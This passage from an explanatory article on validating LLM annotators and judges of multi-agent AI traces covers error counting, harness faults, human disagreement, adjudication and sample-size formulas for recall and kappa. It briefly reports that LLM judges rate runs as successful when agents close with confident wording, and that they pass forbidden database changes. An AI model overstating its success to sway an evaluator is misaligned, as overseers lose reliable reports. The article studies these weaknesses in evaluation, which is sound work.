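The LLM made about 120 flags in both comparisons, while person 1 made about 91 and person 2 about 117. The LLM therefore appears to flag too much when compared with person 1, but its errors are almost evenly balanced between extra and missed flags when compared with person 2. A team that had hired only person 1 might have rewritten the prompt to make the LLM more cautious and so reduced its agreement with person 2.

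### One error or several?

An agent that clicks the wrong button ten times has made one mistake or ten, depending on the convention. If a person marks all ten clicks and the LLM marks only the first, a score based on steps counts nine misses, even though the two differ only in how they count repeated mistakes.

Reviewers in the audit by Huang and colleagues often disagreed about whether to mark every repetition of an error or only its origin. Models differed in the same way. Three more LLMs labelled a separate sample of 90 traces, and Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 tended to mark smaller and repeated irregularities, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro were more selective. At least three of the four models agreed on 174 errors. Gemini had marked 157 of these, which made up 69% of its labels. The models thus largely agreed on a core set of errors, but models can share mistakes, so these labels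 aren't necessarily correct.

Labels for whole traces avoid the problem. *AlphaDiana* counts each error code at most once per run, but this makes a run with one repeated search look the same as a run with fifty. Huang and colleagues propose giving all repetitions of an error a shared identifier and marking the earliest step separately, which would let a team count the error once or count every repetition.

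### Rare failure modes

Rare failure modes attract many false flags, and people also have less practice with them. The people who wrote the definition may have seen only two or three examples, and the reviewers who check the LLM annotator may see none.

When the annotator misses errors, a failure mode can also look rarer than it is. In Huang and colleagues' data, malformed output accounts for 0.2% of the annotator's labels, or about six of the 3,044, so an audit of 73 labels would probably include none of them. Yet the auditors added errors that included malformed tool arguments and outputs, and one of the five errors that both auditors found was a stray piece of HTML inside a tool call. One case isn't enough to conclude that the annotator generally overlooks this type of error, but it illustrates why checking only flagged traces would be inadequate.

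An unusually low error count for a whole framework is also suspect. The annotator found one error in 42 ChatDev traces, while the other eight combinations averaged between 0.9 and 3.5 errors per trace. ChatDev may have made very few errors on those tasks, or the annotator may have trouble reading its logs. A team could find out by reading a few of the traces in which the annotator found no errors.

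### Information the annotator did not see or did not use

An annotator can't recognise a failure when the evidence is missing from its input. Mohammadi's judge saw only the request and the final reply, so it had to guess. Recall can still look high when a judge guesses, so Mohammadi recommends reporting the flag rate on faulty runs minus the flag rate on the clean runs they were made from. If the difference is zero, the flags contain no information about the fault, however high the recall.

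Giving an LLM judge more input does not always improve its agreement with human experts. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) tested 12 LLM judges on more than 1,300 traces of web agents, which experts had labelled for success, unintended side effects and unnecessary repetition. Judges using simpler representations of a trace could agree with the experts more than earlier, more elaborate approaches did.

Judges may also ignore evidence they have. Advani asked five LLM judges whether customer-service agents had completed their tasks, using conversations that included the tool results. The score was the chance that a judge would rate a random false success as more likely to have failed than a random real success, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. No judge exceeded 0.65 under any prompt. For the three judges Advani examined more closely, confident wording at the end of a conversation raised the completion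 rating by 0.27 to 0.36 on a 0-to-1 scale, whether or not the agent had completed the task.

The best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 0.576 with the full conversation. Removing the agent's closing message raised this to 0.640, and adding the full task specification instead raised it to 0.632. Neither change came close to solving the problem. These judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may do better. Still, Im's judges also passed forbidden database changes in conversations that ended smoothly, so traces that end confidently without a matching database change are good ones to check for misses.

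### Software failures blamed on an agent

Agents run inside a harness, the software that builds their prompts, calls the model and passes on messages and tool results. When the harness breaks, the trace can look as if an agent made a mistake. Li and colleagues give the example of a failed tool call, which may come from an argument the agent invented or from a valid request to a service that was down. If the taxonomy covers only agents' behaviour, the annotator and the human reviewer must either label both as agent failures or leave the outage unlabelled.

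While reading the hand-built runs in Who&When, Wang and colleagues found a crash caused by the model provider's content filter blocking a call by the orchestrator. A text search of the whole benchmark then found this crash in 26 of the 58 hand-built runs and none of the 126 automatically assembled ones. In 25 of the 26, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The benchmark labels the orchestrator as the agent at fault in four of these 25 runs and another agent, mostly the web surfer, in the other 21.

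Those are human labels, so the usual comparison of LLM labels with human ones would hide the problem. An LLM annotator that attributed the failure to the web surfer would agree with the reference, and one that reported the crash would count as wrong. The human labels may still be right in some runs, because the web surfer could have ruined the task before the filter stopped the run. But a developer who saw only the labels would try to improve the web surfer and never learn about the filter.

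Before drawing any conclusions, Zavattari and colleagues discovered that the harness was leaving the agent's first question out of its next prompt. As a result, in 45% to 67% of episodes across three models, the agent asked a reasonable question, received the answer and asked again. An annotator could easily mark this as step repetition or loss of conversation history. When the researchers restored the missing question, the repetition disappeared in both models they retested. To find such a fault, a reviewer needs the exact prompt the agent received at each step, because the conversation log looks complete.

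### How to find the clusters

To find where disagreements cluster, a team can start with a table that has one row for each combination of trace and failure mode labelled by both a person and the annotator. Each row needs the two labels, the framework, the trace length and a trace identifier. Rows where the labels agree have to stay in the table because they are needed for the denominators. Misses should be calculated as a share of real failures, and false flags as a share of non-failures. Otherwise, a failure mode with many misses may stand out only because it is common. In the 1,000-decision example, the miss rate is 23% and the false-flag rate is 2.8%.

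The first table should count disagreements by failure mode and by direction, meaning whether the annotator missed the failure or falsely flagged it. Direction matters because an evaluator's errors can run mostly one way. Im's small judge mostly passed bad runs, while *AgentRewardBench* found that rule-based checks of web agents tend to reject valid ones. It also helps to list traces in which the annotator missed one mode and falsely flagged another. If the same two modes keep appearing together in that list, the boundary between them is probably unclear.

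Framework and length come next, preferably together. In Who&When, for example, most of the long traces are hand-built ones, so a difference by length may be a difference by framework. Pooled rates can also hide a difference. On the same benchmark, *AlphaDiana*'s annotator marked repetition in 36.8% of incorrect runs with the OpenCode harness and 39.4% with the ZeroClaw harness. Within each of the three underlying models, the gap was between 8 and 14 percentage points, but pooling hid most of it because the two groups had different mixes of models.

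A cluster should also span several traces. When *AlphaDiana* sorted steps by function, tool use made up 61% of all steps in one group of 75 incorrect runs, but every tool-use step came from a single very long run. Averaging the share for each run instead gave 1.3%.

The table shows where the disagreements are but not why, so reviewers should read the traces in the largest cells, plus some from elsewhere for comparison, and record a cause for each disagreement. Wang and colleagues' annotator assigned incorrect verification (3.3) to 44 runs, but the underlying errors were of five kinds, including invented facts, wrong decisions and garbled handovers between agents. A team that treated those 44 runs as one problem would probably fix only part of it.

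| Cause | What the reader finds | A quick test |
|---|---|---|
| Distant evidence | The label depends on widely separated steps, or on a step that never happened | Show the annotator the relevant steps side by side |
| Unclear boundary | Both sides describe the same fault but name it differently | Add a rule for the borderline case and relabel |
| Counting | Both sides see the error but mark it a different number of times | Merge the repetitions and count again |
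| Rare mode | The prompt has few examples of the mode, or none | Add examples from other traces |
| Missing input | The deciding fact is absent from what the annotator read | Add the fact and run the annotator again |
| Unused input | The fact is there, but the label follows the agent's own claim | Remove the claim and run the annotator again |
| Software failure | The log contains a crash, or the agent's prompt lacks something it needed | Search for error messages and inspect the prompts |

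*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) offers a way to choose cases when there are too many to read. It ran five judging methods on 931 traces and kept those where at least four disagreed with the human label. For each of these, the researchers collected the task, the human label, the direction of the error, all five judges' reasoning and the main screenshots, then assigned one of seven causes. Selecting traces this way removes errors caused by one badly worded prompt and most cases that a better prompt could easily fix. Some of the remaining cases may be mistakes in the human label.

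Apparent clusters need to be confirmed on fresh traces because small cells easily produce false patterns. Suppose the 1,000 decisions come from two frameworks. The 60 disagreements then fall into 28 cells, one for each mode in each framework, with an average of just over two per cell. Even if a disagreement were equally likely to fall in any cell, at least one cell would have five or more by chance about 84% of the time, and six or more about 43% of the time. Splitting each cell into three bands by trace length would create 84 cells, most with one disagreement or none.

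To check whether a cluster is real, a team can write down the suspected pattern and then test it on traces that were not used to find it. For instance, the annotator may have falsely flagged step repetition in six of 35 traces from one framework (17%), compared with 2.8% overall. The team could draw new traces from that framework until it has 30 in which people find no step repetition. The chance of three or more false flags in those 30 is only about 5% if the framework's true false-flag rate is 2.8%, but about 90% if it is 17%. The true rate will often be lower than the rate first observed, because chance helped the cluster stand out. If it is really 10%, the chance of three or more false flags is only 59%, so finding fewer than three would not rule out a cluster.

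Zavattari and colleagues had to abandon two plausible patterns. They inferred from their first two models that a simple measurement could predict which of two methods would correct an agent's habit of asking too much. They wrote down this rule, which fitted both models, before testing it on a third, where it failed. A revised rule fitted the models it was based on but also failed on a later one.

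## Who is right when a person and the annotator disagree?

When a person and the LLM annotator disagree, either may have made a mistake, or the definitions may allow both labels. Knowing where disagreements cluster isn't enough to tell which explanation applies to a particular case.

The median run from the first section can produce each of these cases. If the annotator doesn't mark incomplete verification (3.2), it is wrong, because the reviewer agent tested only one list. The team should look for the same miss elsewhere and improve the prompt. If a person skims the programmer's second message and doesn't notice that the code is unchanged, the human label for ignored input (2.5) is wrong. The team should correct that label and leave the prompt alone, since rewriting the prompt to match it would make the annotator worse. Step repetition (1.3) may have no right answer yet. If the definition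 doesn't say how many repeats are needed, neither label is a mistake, and the team has to settle the definition before it can score the person or the annotator.

### How much people disagree about agent failures

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failed traces that include everything each agent read as well as what it wrote. Three people, each with at least a year's experience developing multi-agent systems, identified the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step. Krippendorff's alpha for their independent first labels was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. Alpha measures agreement on the same scale as kappa but works with any number of raters. According to the paper, the traces were divided evenly among the three people, so it is unclear how many traces more than one person labelled at that stage.

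How often people agree with each other depends heavily on the question they are asked. For *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), graduate students judged whether agents that operate a computer had completed their tasks, and pairs of students agreed on 89% to 99% of runs. In a pilot for *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), a method for finding the critical error in a long trace, three people marked every faulty step in 50 failed runs. They then classified each error by whether a later step repaired it, a later step relied on it, or nothing used it again. For *Repair or Resample?* (2026), Luan, Yu and colleagues had three people sort 536 failed runs into four categories drawn from MAST.

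| Question | Study | Agreement beyond chance |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent complete the task? | *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* | 0.77 to 0.88 |
| Which agent is responsible? | Chen and colleagues | 0.72 |
| Which step was decisive? | Chen and colleagues | 0.64 |
| Which category fits the failure best? | Luan and colleagues | 0.62 |
| Which steps contain an error? | *TRAJDEBUG* | 0.54 |
| What became of the error? | *TRAJDEBUG* | 0.38 |
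| Did the agents repeat themselves or stall? | Luan and colleagues | 0.37 |

The studies use different traces and slightly different statistics, so small gaps in this table mean little. But people find it easier to agree that a run failed than to agree on why. *ATBench* (2026), a benchmark of unsafe agent behaviour, shows the same contrast within one set of traces. Three graduate students with the full definitions labelled 50 of its traces, and their labels matched the final audited ones 84.7% of the time for the source of the risk and for the resulting harm, but only 67.3% for the failure mode. An LLM annotator that matched two-thirds of those failure modes would do about as well as the students.

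Published agreement figures can also leave out the hardest cases. The software-repair part of the main *TRAJDEBUG* data set began with 110 failed runs. The researchers dropped 24 of them because no two of the three annotators chose the same critical step, then reported a kappa of 0.67 on the remaining 86. A team that labels every trace it receives should expect lower agreement.

In and colleagues argue that much of this disagreement is legitimate. Their experts disagreed about which step caused the failure in up to about 60% of cases. In one example, an analyst who expects the agents to start with a web search blames an early step, while another accepts an attempt to solve the task with code and blames a later one. The researchers therefore keep every expert's answer and rank the steps by the share of experts who marked them. A developer can start with the steps that everyone marked. An annotator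 that picks a step only one expert chose isn't simply counted as wrong.

### Even unanimous labels can change

Luan and colleagues also had someone re-examine labels that people had already given. After the three annotators had worked independently, a fourth person read the complete trace along with their labels and evidence, then wrote the final label and could overrule all three. Each label combined the categories present, the main category and the exact place in the trace, so two people counted as disagreeing if they differed on any one of these.

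| The three independent labels | Runs | The fourth person's decision |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | 210 | kept 187, changed 23 |
| Two against one | 214 | sided with the two in 124 and the one in 48, wrote a new label in 42 |
| All different | 112 | chose one of the three in 77, wrote a new label in 35 |

The fourth person changed 11% of the unanimous labels. When two annotators outvoted one, the fourth person kept the majority's label only 58% of the time, so a simple majority vote would have produced a rather different data set. Many of the changes concerned failures that people had overlooked. The fourth person added 123 category labels that none of the three had given, 86 of them for repeated or stalled progress. The fourth person also removed labels, including 16 that all three annotators had given for violating a task constraint.

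The fourth person could be wrong. Nobody checked their decisions, and they had just read the other three opinions, so their judgment wasn't independent. The changes do show that three people can all miss the same thing, as language models do.

The low agreement on repetition comes largely from the definition. Luan and colleagues added a rule that an agent's repetition counts only after it is clear from the trace that the current plan can't succeed. A single justified retry doesn't count, nor does a retry with new information. In the median run, the programmer reposted the code after the reviewer had pointed out the fault, so the repost would probably count as repetition under this rule. The annotator's "false flag" for 1.3 would then be correct.

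Evidence from outside the trace can sometimes test both people's and models' labels. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) compares labels with the agent's measured probability of success at different points in a run. A person with a software-engineering background and Claude Opus 5.5 each labelled 30 failed runs and 10 successful ones without knowing which were which. The model marked no mistake in any successful run or in 11 of the failed ones. In 15 of the other 19 failed runs, it marked a step after the decisive drop in the agent's chances or after the point of no return. Most of the person's labels also fell where the chances had already dropped or weren't changing. People and models may both tend to mark the point where an error becomes visible rather than where it lowered the agent's chances, and comparing their labels with each other would not reveal this.

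### Why contested cases can flatter an LLM

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) shows that people often disagree with each other, and that testing whether an LLM does better than they do on the disputed cases can easily mislead. It reanalyses three data sets in which several people had rated code summaries, code readability or commit messages (the short notes that programmers attach to a change). None of these are agent traces, but the comparison works the same way for failure labels.

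The method of He and colleagues first groups items by how much people agree. Six people had scored each of 400 commit messages from 0 to 4. A message went in the high-consensus group if all six scores were identical, the partial group if the highest and lowest differed by one point, and the low group if they differed by two or more. On how well a message explains the reason for a change, half of the messages were in the low group. Agreement among the six people was 0.69 over all messages but only 0.40 in that group, so the overall figure overstates how much they agreed on those messages.

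On the disputed messages, GPT-4's scores had an agreement of 0.63 with the median human score, while people's agreement with each other was 0.40. These figures aren't directly comparable, because a median smooths out individual slips and is easier to match than another person's score. He and colleagues therefore compared each person with the median of the other five. On this measure, people reached 0.57, and GPT-4's remaining lead of 0.06 was not statistically significant. Over all 400 messages, people were slightly ahead, at 0.78 against GPT-4's 0.75.

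Even with one person held out, using the same people's disagreement to choose the items causes another problem. Suppose four people answer yes-or-no questions, and each is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. Three form a panel and the fourth stands in for the LLM judge. Any two of them agree on 68% of questions, but the fourth person agrees with the panel's majority on 74%, because the vote removes some individual mistakes.

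If we keep only the questions on which the panel split two to one, agreement within the panel falls to 33%, because only one of the three pairs of members agrees on each question. The fourth person still agrees with the majority on 68% of these questions and so appears twice as reliable as the panel, although all four people are equally good. Holding out a panel member doesn't help, because the other two either both disagree with that person or disagree with each other.

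He et al. found this effect in the code summaries, which three people had rated. On summaries that received three different scores for the adequacy of their content, GPT-4-turbo led the held-out raters by 0.43 for both Java and Python. The researchers then put one of the human raters in the judge's role and counted a summary as contested when the other two disagreed. The human judge led by 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python, while GPT-4-turbo, tested on the same summaries against the same two raters, led by only 0.26 and 0.30. Its apparent advantage was therefore no larger than a person's would have been in the same position. Across all the Java summaries, GPT-4-turbo was well behind the held-out raters, at 0.58 against 0.84.

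The newer models Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 were not consistently better than the older judges. He and colleagues recommend that people continue to review contested items, and that researchers report the judge's agreement with people and the matched figure for agreement between people separately for each consensus group. For comparisons that need one number, they propose a score on which 0 means random rating and 1 means agreeing with people as closely as people agree with each other. The score gives more weight to items that people agree on, so the disputed commit messages make up half of the data set but only 17% of the weight.

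Few teams that label agent traces will have enough raters to copy all of this. The held-out comparison needs at least four raters to smooth the target properly, and the version that selects items with one half of the panel and scores them with the other needs six. With two or three reviewers, a team can compare the LLM with each person separately, and people with each other, over all the traces in the sample, as *AlphaDiana* did. The alternative annotator test uses a similar held-out comparison to decide formally whether an LLM can replace people.

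### Separating ambiguity from annotator error

A team also needs to know how many of its disagreements a better annotator could remove. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, estimate this with a small extra test. Once the reference labels exist, two new people who had no part in making them label a few dozen of the same items, with exactly the instructions the LLM received. Their errors against the reference serve as a measure of how ambiguous the task is:

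error due to ambiguity = (human error rate × model error rate) / (human error rate + model error rate)

The method attributes the rest of the model's error rate to the model itself. Xu and colleagues developed it for ordered scales, such as a grammar score from 1 to 4, and apply the formula separately to one-level errors and larger errors. They suggest adding examples when one-level errors dominate and revising the definitions when larger errors do.

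Failure labels have no such scale, but a team could apply the formula separately to misses and false flags. In the 1,000-decision example, the annotator misses 36 of 156 real failures, or 23%. If two new people missed 10% of them, the formula would attribute about 7 of the 23 percentage points to ambiguity and 16 to the annotator. A better prompt might then fix 25 of the misses but probably not the other 11. Nobody has validated this adaptation, and Xu and colleagues tested the original formula on only four education tasks.

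In those tasks, GPT-5 made fewer errors than GPT-3.5, and almost all of the improvement was in errors the formula attributed to the model. The estimated error from ambiguity changed by less than 1%. Xu and colleagues regard this as support for the method, but the formula produces much of that stability. If people err on 10% of items and a model's error rate falls from 40% to 30%, the ambiguity estimate falls from 8% to 7.5% and the estimate of the model's own error falls from 32% to 22.5%. These estimates are the same whichever kind of error the model reduced, because the formula uses only the two error rates and doesn't account for whether people and the model erred on the same items.

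A team with a few dozen disagreements learns more by checking them one by one. Two new reviewers can label the disputed traces without seeing either earlier label. Mixing in some undisputed traces keeps the reviewers from expecting a problem in every trace. If both agree with the reference, the annotator probably made a mistake. If both agree with the annotator, the reference is suspect. If they split, the definition may be unclear or one of them may have made a mistake, and their written reasons should help show which.

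### When the reference label is wrong

Errors in reference labels can be common, though the clearest count comes from a study of documents rather than agents. In *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model*, Dobrovolskyi (2026) trained a model to recognise files that contain passwords, medical records, malicious code and other sensitive material. Two reviewers relabelled 200 of the test documents without seeing the benchmark's labels or the model's output, and they agreed with each other on 197. The model and the benchmark disagreed on 25 documents, and the reviewers concluded that the benchmark was wrong on 15 of them and the model on 10.

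The model's accuracy after the review was 90.8% on 195 documents, with five ambiguous ones left out. That implies about 18 errors rather than 10, so the published counts don't quite match. The 60% also isn't a reliable estimate for agent traces, which are longer and harder to label than most documents. Still, a developer who had treated all 25 disagreements as the model's mistakes would have been wrong about most of them.

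If the same share applied to the 60 disagreements in the 1,000-decision example, 36 would be errors in the human labels and 24 would be the annotator's. The annotator's apparent accuracy would rise from 94% to 97.6%. But reviewing only disagreements can only raise this figure, because it misses the cases where the annotator and the person made the same mistake. If both were wrong on 2% of the 940 agreements, the annotator would have another 19 errors and an accuracy of 95.7%. Adjudicators should therefore also review a random sample of the labels on which both sides agree.

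### How to run the review

Reviewers should start blind, as Im and a colleague did with their 120 runs. They need the definitions and the complete trace, including the prompts and tool results. Chen and colleagues judged that in at least 21% of the Who&When failures, a developer could not reliably find the cause from the agents' outputs alone. If the question is whether a run contains a failure, the sample should include some successful runs, because a reviewer who knows that every run failed will look for something to blame.

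For each failure mode, the reviewer records a label, the steps that support it, a short reason and whether they are certain of the label. In and colleagues also asked their experts what the agent should have done instead, which reveals differences like the one between the web-first and code-first analysts. In the *TRAJDEBUG* pilot, annotators could not give reasons as vague as "the agent seems off-track", and a step counted as an error only if they could cite evidence.

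A second person should label part of the sample independently, because measuring how far people agree requires overlapping labels. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, second annotators labelled 30% of the runs from three agents, covering every task category, and a third person resolved the disagreements.

The adjudicator then rereads the trace. They should see the competing labels and reasons without knowing which came from the LLM, and write down the decision and the evidence for it. One person can decide, as in Luan and colleagues' study, or the annotators can discuss the case until they agree. In Chen and colleagues' study, the annotators discussed every trace that any of them had marked as uncertain, rather than voting, and then checked some of each other's labels. Discussion may bring out evidence that a vote would miss, but the most confident person may also win the argument, so people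 should write down their reasons before they talk.

The original labels need to stay in the record next to the final one. Agreement has to be calculated from the independent labels, because the final labels in TraceElephant are unanimous by design and would give a perfect score. Luan and colleagues released all of their labels, so anyone can see how often the fourth person overruled a majority.

Adjudicators also need to be able to call a case undecidable. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SearchAuditor*, had people label failed runs of agents that search the web, and allowed them to discard a run for any of five reasons:

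- the answer was in fact acceptable;
- the task was ambiguous or its official answer was out of date;
- part of the trace was missing;
- the deciding evidence never entered the trace;
- several errors mattered equally.

An automatic evaluator had marked 1,674 runs as wrong, and the annotators discarded 431 of them, about a quarter. The last reason for discarding a run wouldn't apply to MAST labels, because a run can have several failure modes, but the other reasons would.

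For the runs they kept, the annotators could mark a range of neighbouring steps as equally acceptable. With GPT-5.5, Liang and colleagues' automatic auditor found the exact step in 44.9% of runs and a step within the acceptable range in 58.7%. A strict score would have counted the difference, about 14% of runs, as errors.

The results should still include undecidable cases. Suppose 10 of the 60 disagreements in the 1,000-decision example were undecidable and the annotator was wrong in the other 50. Its accuracy would be between 94%, if all 10 were counted as errors, and 95%, if none were. Dropping the 10 without saying so would hide that range and how often cases can't be decided from the definitions.

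### Should reviewers see the model's label?

Blind review takes more work than correcting a draft, so many projects show reviewers the LLM's labels from the start. This risks anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a suggestion. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found anchoring in crowdworkers who received LLM suggestions on a deliberately ambiguous task. The researchers caution that crowdworkers may be unusually easy to influence and leave open whether experts would reject bad suggestions more often. Nobody seems to have run the same experiment with experienced developers and agent traces.

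If reviewers do drift towards the draft, the validation sample overstates the annotator's accuracy and can also overstate agreement among people. For *Failure as a Process* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels and evidence for 1,794 runs of coding agents, and two people then checked each complete trace and settled every label. Their kappas of 0.78 to 0.94 are higher than most in the table above, but some of that agreement may come from both people having started with the same draft.

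*TRAJDEBUG* checked its own data for anchoring. Its annotators had seen suggestions from three models, and their final labels matched any one model's suggested step between 31% and 77% of the time. The paper points out that no single model consistently determined the result. That rules out wholesale copying, but the annotators may still have leaned towards whichever suggestion seemed most plausible. Measuring how much they did would require a comparison with people who saw no suggestions.

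Annotators may need a model's help to read the traces properly. Liang and colleagues' failed runs average 65,100 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or roughly 49,000 words. At an ordinary reading speed, one trace would take more than three hours, and all 1,243 would take over 4,000. People who have to skim will miss things too, so an unassisted label isn't necessarily better. Claude Opus 4.6 therefore proposed likely error regions, each with a rationale and a category, and the annotators could correct, move or discard each proposal.

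Liang and colleagues excluded their drafting model from the comparison of LLM auditors so that no auditor would be judged against labels it had helped write. But one auditor, Claude Opus 4.8, came from the same family as the drafting model, and related models often make the same mistakes. Each run also had only one annotator, so we can't tell from the data how much the drafting model's proposals influenced the labels.

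In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of what short texts reveal about their writers, annotators gave their own label before seeing the model's output, and an expert settled the disagreements. Some of the model's labels were correct ones that people had missed, such as the vegetarian label for an Italian remark that a dish "doesn't look vegetarian". This compromise keeps an independent human label for measuring accuracy while still using the model to find oversights.

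A tool can help reviewers navigate very long traces without suggesting a verdict, for example by listing every tool call or linking each claim of success to the test results before it. If reviewers also need the LLM's proposals, the team can have a random part of the sample reviewed without them and compare how often the blind and assisted labels match the annotator's. Higher agreement among the assisted labels could mean that reviewers deferred to the LLM or that its evidence helped them notice more. Adjudicating some labels from both groups would help to tell which. Until the team knows, only the blind labels should count towards the annotator's measured accuracy.

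## How many traces must people check?

MAST's published kappa of 0.77 came from ten traces. Whether ten are enough depends on the team's goal, which may be to estimate an error rate, recall or kappa, to find out if a certain error occurs at all, or to justify using the LLM annotator in place of a person.

The calculations below assume that the blind human labels are correct and that the team draws traces at random. A team that deliberately draws some kinds of trace more often has to weight the results.

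### Estimating an error rate

The simplest case is one label per trace, for example whether the annotator was right about step repetition. The usual formula for the sample size is

n = z² × p × (1 − p) / d²

where p is the expected error rate, d is the margin of error and z is 1.96 for a 95% confidence interval. A method for calculating 95% intervals should capture the true rate in 95% of samples.

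With an expected error rate of 6% and a margin of two percentage points, the formula gives 542 traces, or 271 hours of reading at half an hour each. Halving the margin to one point quadruples the sample to 2,167 traces, while widening it to five points reduces the sample to 87.

If the team only wants to know how many labels are wrong in a fixed set of N traces, it needs fewer, because every trace it checks is one less to guess about. The finite-population correction allows for this:

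corrected n = n / (1 + (n − 1) / N)

For the 1,642 MAST traces, the finite population correction reduces the number of traces to check from 542 to 408. The correction doesn't apply if the team wants to know how well the annotator will do on next month's traces, because those aren't in the set.

After the check, the team needs an interval around the rate it observed. The standard Wald interval puts the observed rate into the first formula and solves for d. This works badly when errors are rare. In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, Anglin (2026) simulated a classifier whose true recall or precision was 0.95. With 20 relevant cases, the 95% Wald interval contained the true value only 66% of the time, and with ten cases, only 40%. About 60% of samples of ten contain no errors, so their Wald interval runs from 100% to 100%.

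The Wilson interval avoids this. For k errors in n labels, it is

(k + z²/2) / (n + z²) ± z × √(k(n − k)/n + z²/4) / (n + z²)

The center of a 95% Wilson interval (z = 1.96) is close to the error rate calculated after adding two errors and two correct labels to the sample. Six errors in 100 labels give a Wilson interval of 2.8% to 12.5%, compared with a Wald interval of 1.3% to 10.7%. With no errors in 100 labels, the Wilson interval is 0% to 3.7%.

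Anglin recommends a simplified version, the Agresti–Coull interval, which actually adds the four labels and then uses the Wald formula. Planning with it also gives somewhat larger samples. For an expected accuracy of 95% and a margin of five points, the Wald formula alone gives 73 labels and Anglin's table gives 93.

### Recall depends on the number of real failures

Only traces that contain the failure help estimate recall. Anglin calculates that estimating a recall of 0.90 with a 90% interval of plus or minus 0.05 requires 99 real positives. If a quarter of the texts are positive, people must label 396 texts to find them. By the same arithmetic, people would have to label 6,600 traces for a failure mode that occurs in 1.5% of them, which would take 3,300 hours at half an hour per trace.

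Even these numbers are a little low, because a sample of 396 texts contains 99 positives only on average, and nearly half of such samples would contain fewer. About 440 texts would give a 90% chance of finding at least 99.

In the MAST validation sample, o1 caught about 17 of 22 real failures, so the Wilson interval for its recall is 57% to 90%, even assuming every label is independent. Anglin's table shows how many real failures are needed for a 95% interval when recall is about 0.75: 70 for a margin of ten percentage points and 285 for a margin of five. A MAST trace contains about 2.2 real failures on average, so 33 traces would be enough for the ten-point margin and 131 for the five-point margin.

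Those numbers are for recall over all 14 modes together. Recall for a single mode takes many more traces:

| Share of traces with the failure | Traces for ±10 points | Traces for ±5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 234 | 950 |
| 10% | 700 | 2,850 |
| 1.5% | 4,667 | 19,000 |

The whole MAST set would contain only about 25 examples of the rarest mode in this table. If people read all 1,642 traces and found that o1 had caught 19 of the 25, they would know its recall on that data set exactly, but the interval for its recall on future traces would still run from 57% to 89%.

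When a rare mode matters, pooled recall is no substitute for measuring recall on that mode. A mode that occurs in 1.5% of traces accounts for less than 1% of all real failures. If the annotator stopped catching it, pooled recall would fall by about half a percentage point, far too little to detect in any realistic sample.

Precision takes much less work to measure because people only need to read the traces that the annotator flagged, which the team can already identify. With the error rates from the 1,000-decision example, the annotator would flag the rare mode in about 65 of the 1,642 traces. People could read all 65 in 32 hours and know exactly how many flags were false, but they would learn nothing about the failures that the annotator had missed.

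### Kappa needs more labels when failures are rare

Cantor (1996), in *Sample-Size Calculations for Cohen's Kappa*, gives a short formula for two raters who make yes-or-no decisions:

N = Q / SE²

SE is the standard error the team is willing to accept, which is the margin divided by 1.96 for a 95% interval. Q is the variance that kappa would have with a single label. It depends on kappa itself and on how often each rater says yes, and Cantor tabulates it. For an expected kappa of 0.8 and a margin of 0.10, the standard error must be 0.051, which gives these sample sizes:

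| Share of labels that each rater marks as a failure | Q | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.360 | 139 |
| 30% | 0.433 | 167 |
| 20% | 0.576 | 222 |
| 10% | 1.043 | 401 |
| 1.5% | 6.47 | 2,487 |

The last row is not in Cantor's table but follows from the same formula. Rare failures need so many labels because chance agreement is high, so each disagreement lowers kappa more. At a failure rate of 1.5%, two raters would agree on 97% of labels by chance. One extra disagreement in a sample of 100 lowers kappa by about 0.34 at that rate, compared with 0.02 at a rate of 50%.

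A team that doesn't know what kappa to expect can use the largest possible Q for its failure rate, as Cantor suggests. At a 10% failure rate, the largest Q is 2.21, which raises the sample from 401 labels to 851.

Cantor's formula covers only two possible labels. With more labels, such as one primary failure mode out of 14, the same failure rates and kappa can arise from different patterns of disagreement, so they no longer determine the variance of the kappa estimate. A method that Flack, Afifi and Lachenbruch published in 1988 assumes the pattern with the largest variance, so its sample size can be larger than necessary. With two labels and equal rates for both raters, only one pattern is possible, and the two methods give nearly the same sample size. In an example from *Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations* (Cesana and Antonelli, 2026), Cantor's method gives 66 subjects and software based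 on Flack's gives 67.

Cesana and Antonelli point out that a sample size chosen for a certain margin of error achieves that margin only about half the time, since the observed variance may be larger than expected. They recommend increasing the sample until the chance of achieving that margin is at least 80%.

*Guidelines of the minimum sample size requirements for Kappa agreement test* (Bujang and Baharum, 2017) suggests doubling the sample when the rating frequencies are unequal. Cesana and Antonelli consider this too generic, and Cantor's numbers support them. A failure rate of 20% requires 1.6 times as many labels as a rate of 50%, a rate of 10% requires almost three times as many, and a rate of 1.5% requires 18 times as many.

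In the MAST comparison, people and o1 each marked about 15% of the labels as failures. With those rates and a kappa of 0.77, Cantor's formula gives a Q of about 0.83. For 140 labels, the standard error is √(0.83 / 140), or 0.077, so the 95% interval for kappa runs from about 0.62 to 0.92. o1's true agreement with people could therefore be higher than the MAST annotators' agreement with each other, or little better than it was without the worked examples.

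A team may only need to show that kappa is above some minimum. Cantor's formula for this purpose is

N = ((1.645 × √Q₀ + 0.84 × √Q₁) / (κ₁ − κ₀))²

where κ₀ is the minimum, κ₁ is the value the team expects, and Q₀ and Q₁ are the matching values of Q. The two constants give a 5% risk of passing an annotator whose kappa is exactly at the minimum, and an 80% chance of passing one that is as good as expected. For a minimum of 0.6 and an expected kappa of 0.77, the formula gives 240 labels. With 140 labels, an annotator whose true kappa is 0.77 would pass only about 56% of the time.

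A low minimum kappa makes the test very easy to pass. Bujang and Baharum list sample sizes as small as two in their tables, and warn that the two kappas must be reasonable estimates.

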